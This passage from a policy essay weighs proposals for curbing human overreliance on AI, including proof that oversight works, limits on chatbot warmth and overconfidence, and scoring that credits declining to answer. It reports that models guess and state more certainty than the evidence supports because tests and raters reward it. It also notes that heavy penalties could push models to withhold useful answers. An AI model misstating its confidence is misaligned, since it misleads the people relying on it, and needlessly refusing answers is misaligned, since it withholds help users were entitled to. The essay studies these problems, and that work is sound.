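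This proposal is attractive because it could address causes that no screen design can fix, such as tiredness and workload. The early monitoring experiments are fairly good evidence on workload, but there is less reason to expect much from a checklist alone. For example, a hospital could tick a box for staff training without making its staff any better at catching mistakes.

A standard test of people's susceptibility to automation bias might one day make assessment cheaper. Laux and Ruschemeier caution that psychologists still dispute how well the Implicit Association Test, which is used to measure unconscious prejudice, predicts what people do. A regulator should therefore want evidence that scores on an automation bias test predict mistakes at work before accepting the test.

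Companies could reasonably complain that "the latest research" keeps changing and sometimes contradicts itself. For instance, explanations that showed similar examples improved people's reliance in one experiment but not in another. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standard to change with the science, but companies also need to know what they must do this year. The standards bodies could publish a dated list of measures and revise it about every two years. The list would sometimes lag behind the research, but companies could follow it and courts could apply it.

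### Making institutions prove that oversight works

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that governments often rely on human oversight to justify using algorithms of doubtful quality. In State v. Loomis, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool for assessing defendants' risk, when sentencing, and trusted their discretion to deal with its concerns about the tool. Green finds this circular, because the court wanted judges to use risk assessments only if they did not change the judges' decisions, and an assessment that changes no decisions is useless. Austria's public employment service similarly praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people raised concerns.

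Under Green's proposal, a government agency would have to publish a report and have the public take part in reviewing it before using an algorithm. The report would explain why the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. Green would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by the police.

For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that follow fixed rules. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs discretion, people alone should make it. In the remaining cases, people should make most or all of the decision, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit.

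Kasneci and Kasneci suggest practical ways to gather the evidence. An organisation could plant errors among the cases its reviewers see, measure how many they catch, and record how long they spend on each case. It should also check whether reviewers can change an outcome, and name one person responsible for the safety of the whole system. The planted errors are the most useful part because they can show which reviewers are careful.

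There is good evidence that human oversight alone is not enough, including the trials in which physicians followed planted errors. The evidence for Green's alternative is thinner, because the case for public review rests on argument rather than trials. Green also argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one, which may be too pessimistic about oversight in general. The claim is plausible for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, but people could check a highlighted route through a large maze much more easily than they could find one. An agency's report would have to show whether its staff can check an algorithm's answer more easily than they could produce one themselves.

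The procedure could also delay a good system while officials continue to make worse decisions without it. Green would apply it only to uses whose stakes exceed some threshold, and points out that an agency can make other reforms in the meantime. But because delaying an algorithm already known to be better still prolongs worse decisions, the review should compare the proposed arrangement with what the agency does now, instead of requiring it to be free of error.

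### Limiting warmth and unfounded certainty

Ibrahim and colleagues worry that chatbots gain unearned trust through empathetic replies, pleasantries and plain statements that people take for confidence. They suggest that, depending on the use, designers revise or minimise even small cues, such as typing indicators and word-by-word answers. A rule based on these concerns would require providers to remove cues that make a system seem more competent than it is, and to stop it from expressing more certainty than the evidence supports.

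Experiments support the concern about tone. People found false health information more credible when it was presented in a conversational style, and longer explanations made people more confident in answers without helping them spot wrong ones. But these experiments changed the wording or length of whole answers, so they don't show that removing a typing indicator would achieve anything.

Warmth also does some good, which makes it hard to restrict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wanted its models to behave, says a model should tell someone at risk of self-harm that they are not alone and that people can help, and few people would want a colder reply. A broad ban on human-like language could also remove useful warnings such as "I'm not sure, but". People who saw this hedge answered more medical questions correctly than people who saw no hedge.

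Regulators would do better to treat certainty and warmth separately. If one in five of the answers a chatbot calls "certain" is wrong, regulators can measure that defect, but they have no similar way to measure how much warmth is too much. A rule on warmth should therefore probably cover only clear deceptions, such as a chatbot saying it has treated patients.

### Giving credit for admitting ignorance

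Kalai and colleagues would change the tests that reward guessing. Ibrahim and colleagues look at an earlier stage, when developers train models on people's ratings of their answers. They cite evidence that raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are right, and that the reward models used in training tend to favour certainty over accuracy. They suggest research into rewards that account for unwarranted certainty. Providers would have to change how they train their models, which would be harder for a regulator to check than the scores they publish.

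Suppose two models each face 100 questions. One always answers and the other declines 20 times.

| | Always answers | Sometimes declines |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 74 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 6 |
| Score with no penalty | 80 | 74 |
| Score if a wrong answer loses 1 point | 60 | 68 |
| Score if a wrong answer loses 3 points | 20 | 56 |

By declining 20 questions, the second model gives up six right answers and avoids 14 wrong ones.

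This proposal has a convincing explanation of why models guess, and Artificial Analysis already publishes a ranking that penalises wrong answers. It is less clear how much the proposal would improve people's decisions. Someone whose chatbot declines to answer may look up the answer, but may also guess.

Any penalty for wrong answers is somewhat arbitrary, and a heavy one could reward models for withholding useful answers. A doctor facing a rare disease might prefer a suggestion with a 30% chance of being right to none at all. Providers could publish scores for several penalties, so buyers could choose the one that fits their use. Providers could also let models answer every question and score their stated confidence, for example with the Brier score, so the doctor would see both the suggestion and how confident the model is in it.

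### What companies say about uncertainty

Companies have already written guidance on many of these points. Passi and colleagues wrote their review to advise designers, not to make promises to users, and it describes research on models that are now old. They favoured methods that make checking easier. In one study they describe, AI-written critiques helped people find 50% more mistakes in AI-generated summaries. In another, extra background information reduced people's agreement with wrong answers from 61% to 47%. But they also warned that people can find explanations convincing even when those explanations contain contradictions and fabrications.

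On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, organised around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. One of the values is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this includes being truthful about what the model "is uncertain about". Another value is strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

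How much this affects users depends partly on how firmly OpenAI applies it. An earlier version of the Model Spec included "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). In the new version, guidelines "remain weak defaults that can be implicitly overcome" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If expressing uncertainty is still a guideline, a user who asks for short, direct answers might lose the hedges without meaning to.

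The 2025 version gave more concrete instructions for medical, legal and financial questions. The model should provide information without definitive professional advice, and add a short disclaimer. In OpenAI's example, a good answer to a user who feels dizzy on standing up would mention that dizziness has many possible causes, describe the most likely one and give guidance on when to see a doctor. A bad answer would be just "You have orthostatic hypotension." Naming other possible causes is more helpful than a standard disclaimer, because it gives the user something specific to ask a doctor about.

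OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the default style in an earlier version of the spec as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the 2026 revision removed most of the detailed style rules and lets style depend more on users' preferences. This change could increase overreliance if users, like the raters who help train models, prefer answers that sound sure.

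A developer's models may not meet the standard it publishes. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In OpenAI's own tests, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. Those scores cover many kinds of behaviour and older models, so they do not measure how often a current model sounds more certain than it should.

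Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue more, while OpenAI relies more on principles and rules of action. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic wanted Claude to acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. This standard also rules out excessive caution, and outsiders could test it by comparing Claude's stated confidence with its accuracy. But it covers only what Claude writes, so Anthropic would have to study users to learn whether they rely on Claude appropriately.

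### Objections to regulating presentation at all

A common objection is that people will learn to ignore compulsory warnings. ChatGPT already displays a general notice about checking important facts, but it is the same for every answer, so it cannot help users decide which answers to check. A law that required a warning wherever an answer might be wrong would put one on every answer. Lawmakers could instead require a warning only when the chance of error is high enough to change what the user should do. To discourage excessive warnings, a regulator should also count how many correct answers people reject.

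Warnings may also drive people away from systems that would help them, as the experiment with first-person hedges suggests. A rule for all companies would stop honest ones from losing customers to rivals whose systems sound more confident, but some people might still stop using AI altogether, which would hurt them if they turned to a worse source. But Passi and colleagues warn that people who start with a wrong idea of what a system can do may also lose trust in it over time and abandon it. The experiments were too short to show whether warnings or mistaken expectations would cause the greater loss.

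Rules can also go out of date, particularly if they prescribe one display, because a useful warning may become harmful as the AI improves. Lawmakers could instead specify the result a display must achieve and require a new test when a provider substantially changes its model. Providers could then be allowed to drop a warning if people did better without it. Frequent testing would burden providers, but a fixed rule could force them to keep a harmful display for years.

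The most troubling objection is that openness about an AI system's errors can shift blame to its users. Green describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. All three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed a "sloppy" investigation, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A warning about this error rate would have given the companies and the chief a better excuse without making the system more suitable for the job.

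A provider could use a confidence figure in the same way, by telling a hospital that the nurse knew an alert was doubtful. To prevent this, a law could state that showing uncertainty does not reduce the provider's responsibility for a poor system or the hospital's responsibility for an overworked ward. Green's procedure would also help, because senior officials would have to defend the system publicly before anyone lower down had to use it.

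The table compares the proposals with the AI Act and the FDA's criteria as they stood in December 2026.

| Proposal | How it should help | Strength of evidence | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show uncertainty in a tested form | Users can see which answers to doubt | Mixed: some displays helped and others backfired | Not expressly required; arguable under the AI Act once its high-risk duties begin |
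| Test and monitor users' reliance | Providers find and correct harmful designs | Good methods for short tests; effect of a legal duty unknown | No express duty to test reliance; EU deployers will have to monitor high-risk systems |
| Put current research into standards | Providers and deployers address causes such as workload | Fairly good on workload, weak on checklists | Possible through European standards without changing the Act |
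| Make institutions prove that oversight works | Institutions cannot use a powerless reviewer as a safeguard | Good that oversight often fails; review procedure untested | The Act will require effective oversight, but not this procedure |
| Limit warmth and unfounded certainty | Users get fewer misleading signs of competence | Moderate for tone and length, weak for small cues | Not in the Act's high-risk articles discussed here or the FDA's criteria |
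| Give credit for admitting ignorance | Models have less reason to guess | Strong on why models guess, weak on users' decisions | No duty; the Commission must encourage accuracy benchmarks |
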